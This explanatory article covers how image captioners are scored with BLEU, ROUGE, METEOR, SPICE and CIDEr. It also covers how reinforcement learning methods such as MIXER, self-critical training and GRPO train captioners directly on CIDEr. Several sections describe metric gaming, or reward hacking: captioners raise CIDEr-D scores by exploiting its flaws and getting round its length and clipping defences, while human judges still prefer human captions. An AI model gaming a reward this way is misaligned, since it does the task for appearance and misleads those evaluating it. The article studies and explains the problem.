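# Training image captioners on CIDEr and similar metrics with reinforcement learning: when higher scores mean worse captions

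## How is an automatic caption scored?

In image captioning, a computer writes a sentence that describes a picture. The task combines two older problems, recognising what an image contains and writing grammatical language. One hoped-for use is describing web images to people who cannot see them. Since about 2015, most captioners have been neural networks that generate a sentence one word at a time from an image.

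Human ratings are the most reliable way to compare captioning systems but also the slowest, so researchers mostly rely on automatic metrics. CIDEr is the best known in captioning. These metrics count the word sequences that a machine's caption shares with captions people wrote for the same image. From 2015 on, researchers also trained captioners directly on the scores using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out outputs and shifts towards those that score higher. Scores rose sharply, but the captions did not always improve, and some acquired broken endings, repetitions or objects that are not in the picture.

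The standard dataset is COCO (Common Objects in Context), a large collection of photographs from Flickr. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to caption it. They collected five captions for each of 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images, and 40 captions for each of 5,000 test images chosen at random. Workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words. They were told not to include unimportant details, proper names or guesses about the past or future, and not to begin sentences with "There is". A human-written caption used to judge a machine's caption is called a reference caption. These rules steer the references towards one short, plain style, which makes them easier for a machine to imitate than free descriptions would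 be.

Reference captions also serve as training material. In cross-entropy training, the ordinary method, the model receives the image and the opening words of a reference caption and has to predict the next word. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in *Show and Tell*, an account of an influential captioner from Google, write the loss for an image $I$ and a reference caption $S$ as

$$L(I,S) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t(S_t)$$

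where $p_t(S_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct word at step $t$. Training lowers this sum over the whole dataset. The final "word" is the end-of-sentence token, a special symbol with which the model ends a caption, so the model learns where to stop in the same way as it learns everything else.

This loss doesn't evaluate complete captions written by the model. During training, the model predicts each word from preceding words written by a person, whereas in use it relies on words it has generated itself. The loss also doesn't include any of the metrics later used to evaluate the captioner. Vinyals and colleagues remark in a footnote that optimising one such metric, BLEU, would be more desirable but is a discrete problem. The score jumps when one word replaces another, so ordinary training has no smooth gradient to follow.

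Training on the metric raises a general worry known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures had stopped tracking inflation. The usual wording is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) adds that deep learning is exposed to the problem by definition, because training a model means making some measure the target. The law is an adage and doesn't specify how much damage to expect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) connects the damage to how the measure errs, and gives an example of over-optimisation when extreme gaps between measure and goal are comparatively common.

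### BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and SPICE

An n-gram is n consecutive words, so "in the" is a 2-gram, or bigram. Four of the five common caption metrics match n-grams, or single words in sequence, between the machine's caption and the references, but they use the matches differently.

BLEU comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed it in the 2002 paper *BLEU* as a quick, cheap substitute for human judges, whose evaluations could take months. BLEU rewards precision, the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It clips the counts, so the caption "giraffe giraffe giraffe" earns credit for only one giraffe if no reference contains the word more than once. The common version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the precision for 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-grams. Precision alone would favour very short captions, so BLEU adds a brevity penalty. Captions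 10 percent shorter than the references lose about a tenth of their score. Chen and colleagues note that BLEU works well over a large body of text but poorly on single sentences, where matching 4-grams are scarce.

ROUGE, which comes from research on text summarisation, instead favours recall, meaning how much of the reference the caption recovers. The version on COCO's evaluation server, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order, gaps allowed, and combines precision and recall with somewhat more weight on recall. A caption can score well on this measure by sharing little more than a sentence frame with the reference. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two COCO captions, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". They share six words in the same order,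 none of which names anything in either picture. The server's formula would give the giraffe caption about 0.63 as a description of the girl. Human captions average 0.48 when scored against five references for the right image.

METEOR, also from translation, aligns the words of the caption with the words of a reference. It accepts exact matches, shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases, so "bike" can match "bicycle". It computes a mean of precision and recall, then lowers it by a penalty that grows with the number of separate chunks the matched words form. A caption with the right words in scattered order therefore scores below one that reproduces whole phrases. If an image has several references, METEOR scores the caption against each and keeps the highest score.

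Unlike the n-gram metrics, SPICE compares scene graphs, which are lists of objects, attributes and relations. Anderson and colleagues proposed it because n-gram overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient for two sentences to mean the same thing. A parser produces one scene graph from the caption and another from the pooled references. The tennis caption gives six items: girl, young girl, standing girl, court, tennis court, and girl on top of court. The giraffe caption shares none of these. The SPICE score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the items. Synonyms count as matches, but an item that is only half right gets no credit.

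SPICE measures what a caption asserts, not how well it reads, so a program could game it with a bare string of objects and attributes. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a separate measure of fluency where captions may not be well formed, though they left it out by default for simplicity. As recently as 2026, *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* described the same set of metrics for captions of traffic scenes and noted that neither the n-gram metrics nor SPICE accounts for fluency.

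### CIDEr, term by term

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation) specifically for captions. It is based on the idea that a good caption resembles what most people write about the image.

The calculation begins by reducing every word to its stem, so that "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish", and by listing all the 1- to 4-grams in the machine's caption and in each reference. Each n-gram then receives a weight made of two factors:

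$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \cdot \log\frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

The count $h_k(s)$ is the number of times n-gram $k$ occurs in sentence $s$, and the first factor is that count as a share of all the n-grams in the sentence. The second factor is the rarity weight, where $|I|$ is the number of images in the dataset and $d_k$ is the number of images with at least one reference that contains the n-gram. In a dataset of 1,000 images, an n-gram that occurs in the references of 200 images weighs log(1,000/200) = 1.61, and one that occurs in the references of 10 weighs log(1,000/10) = 4.61. A word such as "a", if it occurs in the references of every image, weighs log 1 = 0 and contributes nothing. The weight is meant to discount words that give little information about a particular picture.

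The weights for all n-grams of one length form a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per n-gram. CIDEr compares the caption's vector with each reference's vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no weighted n-gram in common, and averages the result over the $m$ references:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c,S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

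The final score is the unweighted mean of $\text{CIDEr}_1$ to $\text{CIDEr}_4$. Single-word matches measure content. Longer n-grams are meant to capture grammar and richer meaning, and no other part of the formula is affected by grammar.

An n-gram that appears in the caption but not in the reference adds nothing to the numerator, but it lengthens the caption's vector, which increases the denominator and lowers the similarity. The drop is larger for rarer n-grams, regardless of how serious a human reader would consider the error. In an invented example that counts only single words, the reference is "a giraffe eating leaves", where "giraffe" and "leaves" each weigh 4.61, "eating" weighs 1.61 and "a" weighs nothing. The incomplete caption "a giraffe eating" has a similarity of 0.73 with the reference. Adding a wrong but common word of weight 1.61, such as "grass", lowers the similarity to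 0.69, while adding a wrong and rare word of weight 4.61, such as "pizza", lowers it to 0.53.

The same weighting reduces the problem of the girl and the giraffe but doesn't remove it. The word "standing" gets little weight because so many captions contain it. But the 4-gram "standing on top of" can be no more common than its rarest word, and is usually much rarer, so a stock phrase can still raise the score even when its individual words add little.

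Because CIDEr averages over references, a caption scores highest when it resembles the references as a group, whereas one close match is enough for a high METEOR score. If four people mention a dog and the fifth mentions only the unusual hat on the dog's owner, a caption about the hat can match only one of the five references.

The rarity weights come from whatever references the user supplies, so the same caption can score differently as part of a different test set. On the metric's code page, Vedantam notes that with a single image every weight is log 1, or zero, so every caption scores zero. For small sets, the page provides ready-made weights from COCO's validation images. An n-gram that occurs in no reference would make the formula divide by zero, so working code, such as aac-metrics' *Source code for aac_metrics.functional.cider_d*, treats it as if it had occurred for one image, which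 gives it the largest possible weight. A novel phrase is therefore penalized more than any other kind of error, even if it is apt.

### CIDEr-D and the published scale

Vedantam and colleagues expected trouble once people tuned algorithms to their metric. Metric gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising a metric by exploiting its flaws and not by writing better captions; its products score high and read badly. To make this harder they proposed a variant, CIDEr-D, in which the D stands for "Defended":

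$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c,S) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\cdot\frac{\min\big(g^n(c),\,g^n(s_j)\big)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

Here $l(c)$ and $l(s_j)$ are the lengths of the caption and the reference, and $\sigma = 6$. As before, the score is the mean over n-gram lengths from one to four.

CIDEr-D drops stemming, so a word matches only in its correct form. With stemming, a caption is not penalized for confusing singular and plural or getting the tense of a verb wrong.

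The exponential term is a Gaussian (bell-curve) length penalty. Vedantam and colleagues added it because basic CIDEr sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated a model's highest-confidence words. A caption two words longer or shorter than the reference keeps 95 percent of its score, compared with 61 percent at six words off and 14 percent at twelve.

That penalty has a loophole, since a program could repeat confident words until the caption reaches the desired length and then stop. Clipping is meant to close it. The minimum in the numerator caps the credit for an n-gram at the number of times the reference contains it, while the surplus copies still lengthen the caption's vector in the denominator. (In the formula as printed, the minimum applies to weights that already include a division by sentence length. The code from aac-metrics uses raw counts instead, which does exactly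 what the verbal description calls for.)

CIDEr and CIDEr-D rank captions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. COCO's evaluation server adopted CIDEr-D, so a "CIDEr" score on COCO is normally a CIDEr-D score. CIDEr-D has safeguards against gaming, but captioners later trained on it learned to get around them.

The factor of 10 only makes CIDEr scores similar in size to those of other metrics, and it confused people from the beginning. When qw219 (2015), in *CIDEr range?*, asked on the forum of the first COCO captioning challenge whether scores ran from 0 to 1, one participant had heard that the maximum was the number of references. Another had found the multiplication by 10 in the code and gave the correct range, 0 to 10. Papers usually multiply by a further 100, so a published score of 100 corresponds to 1.0 out of a possible 10. Only a caption identical to all its references could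 score 10, and five people hardly ever write the same sentence. On COCO's development images, Vinyals and colleagues report published-scale scores of 5.1 for random captions, 36.5 for a nearest-neighbour baseline, which reuses existing captions, and 85.4 for captions by people.

A human caption thus earns less than a tenth of the theoretical maximum. Chen and colleagues got the same figure by collecting one extra caption for each test image and scoring it like a machine's. They attributed the low agreement to the many equivalent ways of saying the same thing. Their study of single words shows that nearly everyone mentions an elephant if there is one in the picture, and there is no other common word for it, but people use an adjective like "bright" far less consistently.

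### How well CIDEr agreed with people

Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr against human judgements. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a reference caption and two candidate captions, without seeing the image, and chose the candidate that was more similar to the reference. Three workers judged each triplet of sentences, and the majority decided it. The researchers repeated the comparison with every available reference for the image, and the candidate that won most of the triplets became the human choice. A metric agrees with people on a pair of candidates if it gives the human choice the higher score.

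"CIDEr: Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation" introduced a new dataset, PASCAL-50S, with 50 captions for each of 1,000 photographs, and compared the metric with human judgments on 4,000 pairs of candidate captions. With 48 references per image, CIDEr gave the higher score to the caption that human judges picked in 84 percent of pairs. The agreement was also 84 percent on a companion set of clip-art scenes. To estimate the highest agreement possible, the study also had people predict the winner from half of the references. On the photographs, people were right 90 percent of the time, and CIDEr, using the same half, was right 82 percent of the time.

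The overall figure is an average over four kinds of pair, 1,000 of each, and they differ greatly in difficulty. Agreement with the human choice, in percent, was as follows:

| Pair of candidates | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human captions of the same image | 71.8 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 64.8 |
| A human caption and one written for another image | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
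| A human and a machine caption | 92.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| Two machine captions | 72.2 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 63.6 |

Each of the metrics can spot a caption that belongs to a different picture. The last row is the relevant one for comparing two captioners, or for training one to prefer its better attempts. In that row, CIDEr was the best of the four metrics but still disagreed with people in more than a quarter of cases, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

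Those results also used 48 references per image, but COCO supplies only five for most of its images. Anderson and colleagues reran the test with five and found that CIDEr's agreement on pairs of machine captions fell to 64.6 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for METEOR and 68.2 percent for SPICE. The machine captions came from five systems built between 2010 and 2013, some of which retrieved existing sentences or phrases. These systems were much cruder than the neural captioners that researchers soon tuned to CIDEr.

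A further check used Flickr8K, an older dataset in which experts had graded how well captions fit their images. CIDEr's scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the grades, slightly above METEOR's 0.56. Unlike the triplets, this check involved judging captions against actual pictures. However, as Anderson and colleagues describe, people had written all the graded captions, and a retrieval system had then matched them to images, often wrongly. The correlation therefore mostly reflects how well CIDEr detects a fluent sentence attached to the wrong photograph. It provides little evidence of how well CIDEr detects clumsy sentences, because the graded captions included hardly any.

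In the triplet question, workers chose which of two sentences was more similar to one a person wrote, not which described the image better, so the 84 percent is evidence only about similarity. Vedantam and colleagues stated the difference explicitly: "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." When they showed workers the image and two candidates and asked for the better one, the answers often diverged from the triplet results, and the workers tended to favour longer sentences. The researchers deliberately designed CIDEr to reward human-like captions, which they regarded as more objective than asking raters to balance grammar, accuracy and coverage in their heads.

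The original CIDEr paper's comparison with older metrics is slightly confusing because it mixes two questions. An appendix compares CIDEr's 84 percent accuracy on similarity with other metrics' accuracy at picking the caption people called better, where METEOR, with five references, reached 79.5 percent. The paper gives no figure for CIDEr on that second question. The original validation therefore supports CIDEr as a measure of how closely a caption resembles typical human captions, but leaves largely untested how well it measures what readers prefer.

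### The 2015 COCO challenge

The first large trial came within months, in spring 2015, when the COCO team held a public competition. Each group could submit captions for the test images to the evaluation server up to five times. The organisers ranked the groups by CIDEr, and human judges then examined the 15 most promising entries together with a set of captions written by people. Vinyals and colleagues, whose entry tied for first place with one from Microsoft Research, report both sets of results. The machine column in the table shows the best value among the top five entries on each measure. The metric scores use five reference captions per image and are multiplied by 100.

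| Measure | Best machine value | Human captions |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr-D | 94.3 | 85.4 |
| METEOR | 25.4 | 25.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 53.0 | 48.4 |
| BLEU-4 | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Judged as good as a human caption, or better | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Passed as written by a person | 32.2% | 67.5% |
| Correctness, 1 to 5 | 4.15 | 4.84 |
| Amount of detail, 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Judged similar to a human description | 23.4% | 35.2% |

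The best machine scored higher than the human captions on every automatic metric, but people rated the human captions higher on every question they were asked, mostly by a wide margin. The human captions ranked eighth by CIDEr, sixth by CIDEr with 40 references per image, and thirteenth out of sixteen by BLEU-4.

The distinction between human-like and well-liked captions cannot fully explain this. The last question in the table is about similarity to a human description, which is close to what CIDEr was built to measure, and people rated the human captions well ahead on that too. Averaging is probably part of the explanation. One person writes a caption in their own words, but a network trained on hundreds of thousands of captions produces the most likely wording, which overlaps with more of the references. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80 percent of the time, the top caption from their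 earlier model was a sentence from the training data.

Anderson and colleagues later used the 255,000 human judgements from the challenge to test the metrics, correlating each metric's scores with the human verdicts across the 15 entries and the human captions. CIDEr had a correlation of 0.43 with the share of captions judged as good as a human one, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.05 for BLEU-4. SPICE reached 0.88 and was the only metric to rank the human captions first. These numbers are rough because there are only 16 data points, one of them far from the rest, and CIDEr's 0.43 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. CIDEr correlated much better with judgements of correctness alone, at 0.81. Its correlation with judgements of detail was slightly negative, at −0.21, but also not distinguishable from zero. CIDEr scores seem to have reflected whether a caption was correct, but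 little else that made people prefer one caption to another.

Vinyals and colleagues nonetheless considered CIDEr the metric closest to human judgement, and used it to choose their system's settings. One setting was the width k of the beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial captions at each step and extends them. With k = 1, the search keeps only the most probable word at each step, and the result is called the greedy caption. A wider search finds captions to which the model assigns a higher probability, and the team expected it to do better. Of the widths they tried, however, 3 gave the highest CIDEr score, and it replaced their earlier setting of 20. This raised their CIDEr score more than any other single change. They concluded either that the model had overfitted its training data or that its training objective, the likelihood of the reference captions, did not match human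 judgement.

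## How does reinforcement learning train a captioner on the score, and how far does the score rise?

Vinyals and colleagues trained their captioner to predict the next word of a reference caption, then tuned its settings on CIDEr. In November 2015, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook proposed using the evaluation metric in training as well, and gave two reasons for it in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

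One obstacle, which Vinyals and colleagues had mentioned in connection with BLEU, is that the metric is not differentiable. The score jumps from word to word, so ordinary training has no gradient to follow.

The other reason is exposure bias. In cross-entropy training, the model only continues sentences begun by people, so when it generates an odd word itself, it has to continue a sentence unlike any it saw in training. Its next word is then more likely to be wrong too, and errors accumulate.

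An earlier remedy, Data as Demonstrator, feeds the model some of its own words during training but keeps the reference caption as the target. In Ranzato and colleagues' example of how this can fail, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The target for the fifth word is still "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" twice. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it has no target words. The model writes a whole caption by itself, and the metric scores it.

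### Words as actions, the score as reward

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, describe captioning in reinforcement learning terms. The network is an agent, and each word it chooses is an action. Its policy, $p_\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$, the numbers that determine these probabilities. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, point out two features that make captioning simpler than most reinforcement learning problems. Each action has a predictable result, because it only adds the chosen word to the sentence. The reward is also zero until the end-of-sentence token, when the metric compares the finished caption with the references.

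Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average score of all the captions $w$ the model might write, weighted by their probabilities:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_w p_\theta(w)\, r(w)$$

No computer can work out this sum. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible strings of just ten words. But its gradient has a convenient form. The score $r(w)$ of a given caption is a fixed number, and only the caption's probability depends on the weights. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, it follows that

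$$\nabla J = \sum_w r(w)\, \nabla p_\theta(w) = \sum_w p_\theta(w)\, r(w)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(w)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(w)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over captions the model produces, so it can be estimated from a sample. The program draws one caption from the model, scores it, and multiplies the score by the gradient of the caption's log-probability, which ordinary training also computes. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It doesn't differentiate the metric, so it works with any metric that returns a number, even one that measures caption quality poorly.

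In this plain form the algorithm is very noisy. CIDEr is never negative, so every sampled caption that scores above zero becomes more probable, including the poor ones. Good captions gain on poor ones only because they get a larger increase in probability on average, and with one sample per image that difference takes many updates to show. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, so that captions scoring above $b$ become more probable and those scoring below it become less so.

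Subtracting a number from every reward may look as if it would change what the model learns. It doesn't, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled caption, because the subtracted term averages out to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(w)\big] = b \sum_w \nabla p_\theta(w) = b\, \nabla \sum_w p_\theta(w) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline from the score leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged, because the caption probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. A well-chosen baseline also reduces the variance of the updates. It can differ from image to image, which helps because some images are much easier to score well on than others.

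### From MIXER to self-critical training

Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from a random starting point. A network with random weights chooses among roughly 10,000 words at each step, and hardly any of the resulting strings earn a reward to learn from. After cross-entropy training, it effectively chooses among about 50. Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), therefore started with cross-entropy training, then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each caption and gradually extended it to the whole caption. A small additional model learned to predict the eventual reward from the network's internal state, and this prediction served as the baseline. With BLEU as the reward, BLEU-4 on COCO rose from 27.8 to 29.2.

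Rennie and colleagues, then at IBM, used a simpler baseline, the score of the greedy caption that the model would produce in actual use. They called the method self-critical sequence training (SCST).

1. Train the captioner with cross-entropy and keep the version with the best CIDEr score on validation images.
2. For each training image, sample a caption by drawing every word at random according to the model's probabilities.
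3. Generate the greedy caption for the same image.
4. Score both captions against the references with CIDEr-D, counting the end-of-sentence token as a word (without it, the model learned to write fragments), and subtract the greedy score from the sampled one.
5. If the difference is positive, make every word of the sampled caption more probable in its place. If it is negative, make every word less probable.

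The method then repeats steps 2 to 5 on the next images. It doesn't need MIXER's additional model, and computing the baseline takes only one more pass through the network.

The size of each push follows from the formula. At every step the network gives each word in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With the loss $L = -J$, a sampled caption $w^s$ and a greedy caption $\hat{w}$, the gradient for the logit $s_{t,k}$ of word $k$ at step $t$ is

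$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{t,k}} = \big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\big(p_t(k) - \mathbb{1}[k = w^s_t]\big)$$

where the last term is 1 for the word the model sampled and 0 for all others.

Suppose the sampled caption scores 1.2 and the greedy caption 1.0 (120 and 100 on the published scale), and one of the sampled words had a probability of 0.1. The difference in reward is 0.2, so the gradient for that word's logit is 0.2 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.18. Training moves against the gradient, which raises the logit by 0.18 times the learning rate, although strictly it changes the weights that produce the logit. The logits of all other words at that position fall in proportion to their probabilities. In the same units, the logit of a word with a probability of 0.5 falls by 0.10, and the decreases add up to 0.18. If the sampled word had already had a probability of 0.9, its logit would rise by only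 0.02. If the two captions' scores were swapped, every change would have the same size and the opposite direction.

In cross-entropy training, a reference word with a probability of 0.1 has a gradient of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. SCST in effect trains the model on its own sampled caption as if it were a reference, but multiplies the gradient by the sampled caption's score minus the greedy caption's score. If the sampled caption scores 0.2 higher, a sampled word with the same probability has a gradient of 0.2 × −0.9 = −0.18. If it scores lower, the multiplier is negative.

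Every word in a caption gets the same weight. If a caption scores well because it contains "giraffe", training makes "giraffe" more probable, but also any clumsy phrase in the same sentence. *The Devil is in the EOS*, a 2025 paper on detailed captions, also notes this uniform treatment. Gao and colleagues object that it wrongly assumes every word contributes equally. They instead estimate the value of each stretch of a caption by completing the sentence from different points and comparing the scores. Rennie and colleagues had tried word-by-word baselines and found no significant further gain on COCO.

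Over many samples, much of the misplaced credit should cancel out, because a phrase that lowers the score will also turn up in low-scoring captions. This only works for faults that lower the score. If a clumsy phrase doesn't lower CIDEr, the update won't remove it, and if it raises CIDEr, the model will learn to write it.

### How far the scores rose

Rennie and colleagues trained on 113,287 COCO images and tested on 5,000 others. Their simplest captioner, which summarises the whole image as a list of 2,048 numbers, had a CIDEr score of 90.9 after cross-entropy training and 106.3 after SCST. The greedy baseline accounts for only a small part of that rise. MIXER with CIDEr as the reward reached 101.9 without a baseline and 104.9 with its learned baseline. About 11 of the 15.4 points therefore came from training on CIDEr without a baseline, and 1.4 from replacing the learned baseline with the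 greedy caption. The pattern was similar for a stronger model that can attend to different parts of the image. Averaged over four training runs, it scored 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned one and 113.8 with SCST.

The 15.4-point gain also slightly overstates the improvement, because both models used greedy decoding. Beam search raises the cross-entropy model to 94.0 but leaves the SCST model at 106.3, which narrows the gap to 12.3 points. Beam search adds little after SCST because the model assigns much higher probability to the words it chooses. Rennie and colleagues give an example with a photograph of a boat in an unusual place. Their ensemble of four attention models, trained with cross-entropy, gave the words of its top caption an average log-probability of −1.23, equivalent to about 0.29 per word. After SCST the figure was −0.19, or about 0.82. The caption also improved,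 from "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it" to "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". The simplest models, however, got the same picture wrong with either kind of training.

On COCO's official evaluation server, an ensemble of four attention models scored 114.7 on CIDEr, compared with 104.9 for the previous best entry. That is a 9 percent gain, but BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR rose by only 1.5 to 3 percent. The earlier entry was a different system, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Human captions had scored 85.4 on the same server, so the machines' CIDEr lead over people had grown from 9 points in the 2015 challenge to 29. Human judges in 2015 had still preferred the human captions.

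Other groups gained less. Delbrouck and Dupont (2018), in *Bringing back simplicity and lightliness into neural image captioning*, compared three captioners before and after training on CIDEr:

| Captioner | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | METEOR before | METEOR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennie and colleagues | 94.0 | 106.3 | 25.2 | 25.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 94.7 | 99.5 | 25.1 | 24.9 |
| Delbrouck and Dupont | 101.8 | 107.1 | 25.8 | 25.8 |

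The middle row comes from a 2017 study by Siqi Liu and colleagues, who also asked people to rate captions. Delbrouck and Dupont give their gain as 6.3 points, although their before and after scores differ by 5.3. CIDEr rose by 5 to 12 points in these experiments, while METEOR hardly moved. If the captions had improved as much as CIDEr suggests, METEOR would probably have risen more.

### Training on each metric in turn

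Rennie and colleagues also trained their simplest captioner separately on each of the four n-gram metrics and scored every version on all four. The first two rows show the same captioner after cross-entropy training only.

| Trained on | CIDEr | METEOR | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, greedy | 90.9 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 52.3 |
| Cross-entropy, beam search | 94.0 | 25.2 | 29.6 | 52.6 |
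| CIDEr | **106.3** | 25.5 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | **25.9** | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | **33.2** | 53.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | 31.6 | **55.4** |

Each version does best on the metric it was trained on, which Rennie and colleagues call "an expected result". Each model learned something specific to its own metric, beyond any quality the four metrics share. On a leaderboard that uses CIDEr, a captioner trained on CIDEr therefore has an advantage over one trained on anything else, regardless of how good its captions are.

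The extreme case is training on METEOR, which raised METEOR by 1.8 points over the greedy cross-entropy model but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5, BLEU-4 from 28.6 to 25.3, and ROUGE-L as well. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of captioning research, describes METEOR as favouring recall, which may be part of the reason. Surplus words barely lower a score that mainly rewards covering the words of the reference, but CIDEr and BLEU penalise them.

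CIDEr became the usual reward mainly because of its results in this table. Training on BLEU or ROUGE-L also raised all four scores above those of the cross-entropy model with greedy decoding, but only the CIDEr-trained model beat the cross-entropy model with beam search on all four. Rennie and colleagues tried rewarding several metrics at once but could not improve on CIDEr alone, so they focused on CIDEr.

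*From Show to Tell* gives another reason for using CIDEr as the reward, that it correlates better with human judgement, but this reason is weaker than it seems. The original evidence for CIDEr concerned similarity to human captions. In the 2015 challenge, METEOR tracked the judges' overall preferences slightly better than CIDEr did, though there were too few systems to be sure. Choosing a reward by that correlation would have meant choosing METEOR, the only metric that lowered all the other scores when used as a reward. A metric's agreement with people on existing captions is evidently a poor guide to what a model will do when trained on that metric.

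The agreement among the four metrics is also less reassuring than it seems, because all four compare words with the same references. SPICE is a somewhat more independent check because it doesn't count n-grams, but the table doesn't include it. Liang (2025) reports SPICE scores for his own small captioner in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*. On COCO, SCST raised CIDEr from 84.3 to 97.6, while SPICE stayed at 16.4. On the much smaller Flickr8K dataset, CIDEr rose from 34.2 to 36.6, but SPICE fell from 10.9 to 10.6 and METEOR from 17.2 to 16.4.

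### From standard practice to specialised use

Within a few years, most captioning research used SCST. *Image Captioning with Context-Aware Auxiliary Guidance* (2020) calls it the most popular training method and attributes this to its needing only one additional pass through the network. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) describes it as "the new standard for training captioning models" and lists applications in video captioning, summarisation and speech recognition. *From Show to Tell* calls CIDEr with SCST the most widely adopted strategy. Researchers typically trained with cross-entropy first and then with CIDEr. Some replaced the greedy baseline with the average score of several captions for the same image.

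By then, a captioner could already reach the top of the COCO rankings without this second stage. In the survey, SimVLM, which was pre-trained on a huge collection of noisy image-text pairs, has a CIDEr score of 143.3 without reinforcement learning. VinVL scored 140.9 with reinforcement learning. AutoCaption, the best model in the survey without large-scale pre-training, scored 135.8. A high CIDEr score is therefore not enough to show whether a captioner was trained on CIDEr.

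N-gram rewards were still in use in 2025 and 2026. Liang kept CIDEr as the reward but replaced SCST with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek developed for language models. GRPO samples a group of captions for each image, here five, and compares each caption's reward with the group's average. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point. GRPO reached a CIDEr score of 100.0 on COCO, 2.4 points above SCST, and raised SPICE to 17.1. Liang also found that validation scores sometimes dropped suddenly during SCST training, whereas GRPO training remained stable.

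Work on captioning satellite and aerial images still uses the older recipe. *Semantic-Spatial Feature Fusion with Dynamic Graph Refinement for Remote Sensing Image Captioning* (2025) uses cross-entropy followed by SCST on CIDEr. *HIMEC* (2026), a system that describes what has changed between two images of the same place, also applies SCST as a second stage. For the same task, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep BLEU and CIDEr as rewards in *MGRL-RSCC* but add others, including one for correctly saying whether anything changed. They observe that recent work has moved beyond rewarding n-grams alone. More generally, *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information* (2026) still refers to cross-entropy training followed by CIDEr-D optimisation as standard practice in image captioning.

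The largest rise was in a video captioner from November 2026, described in *A Semantics-First Approach to Multimodal Video Captioning with Frozen Encoders* (Chiwara and Guven, 2026) and built on Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its CIDEr score on validation videos was 0.79 after cross-entropy training and 62.0 after a modified form of SCST. Chiwara and Guven attribute the low first score to wordiness. Even when prompted to be brief, the model wrote about 1.7 times as many words as the references contained. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts by meaning, rose only from 0.89 to 0.94. Most of the gain in CIDEr probably came from learning to write captions of the expected length and style. The modifications to SCST lower the baseline when sampled captions lag behind greedy ones and reward the model for keeping its word choices varied. Without them, training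 collapsed and CIDEr fell to 0.11.

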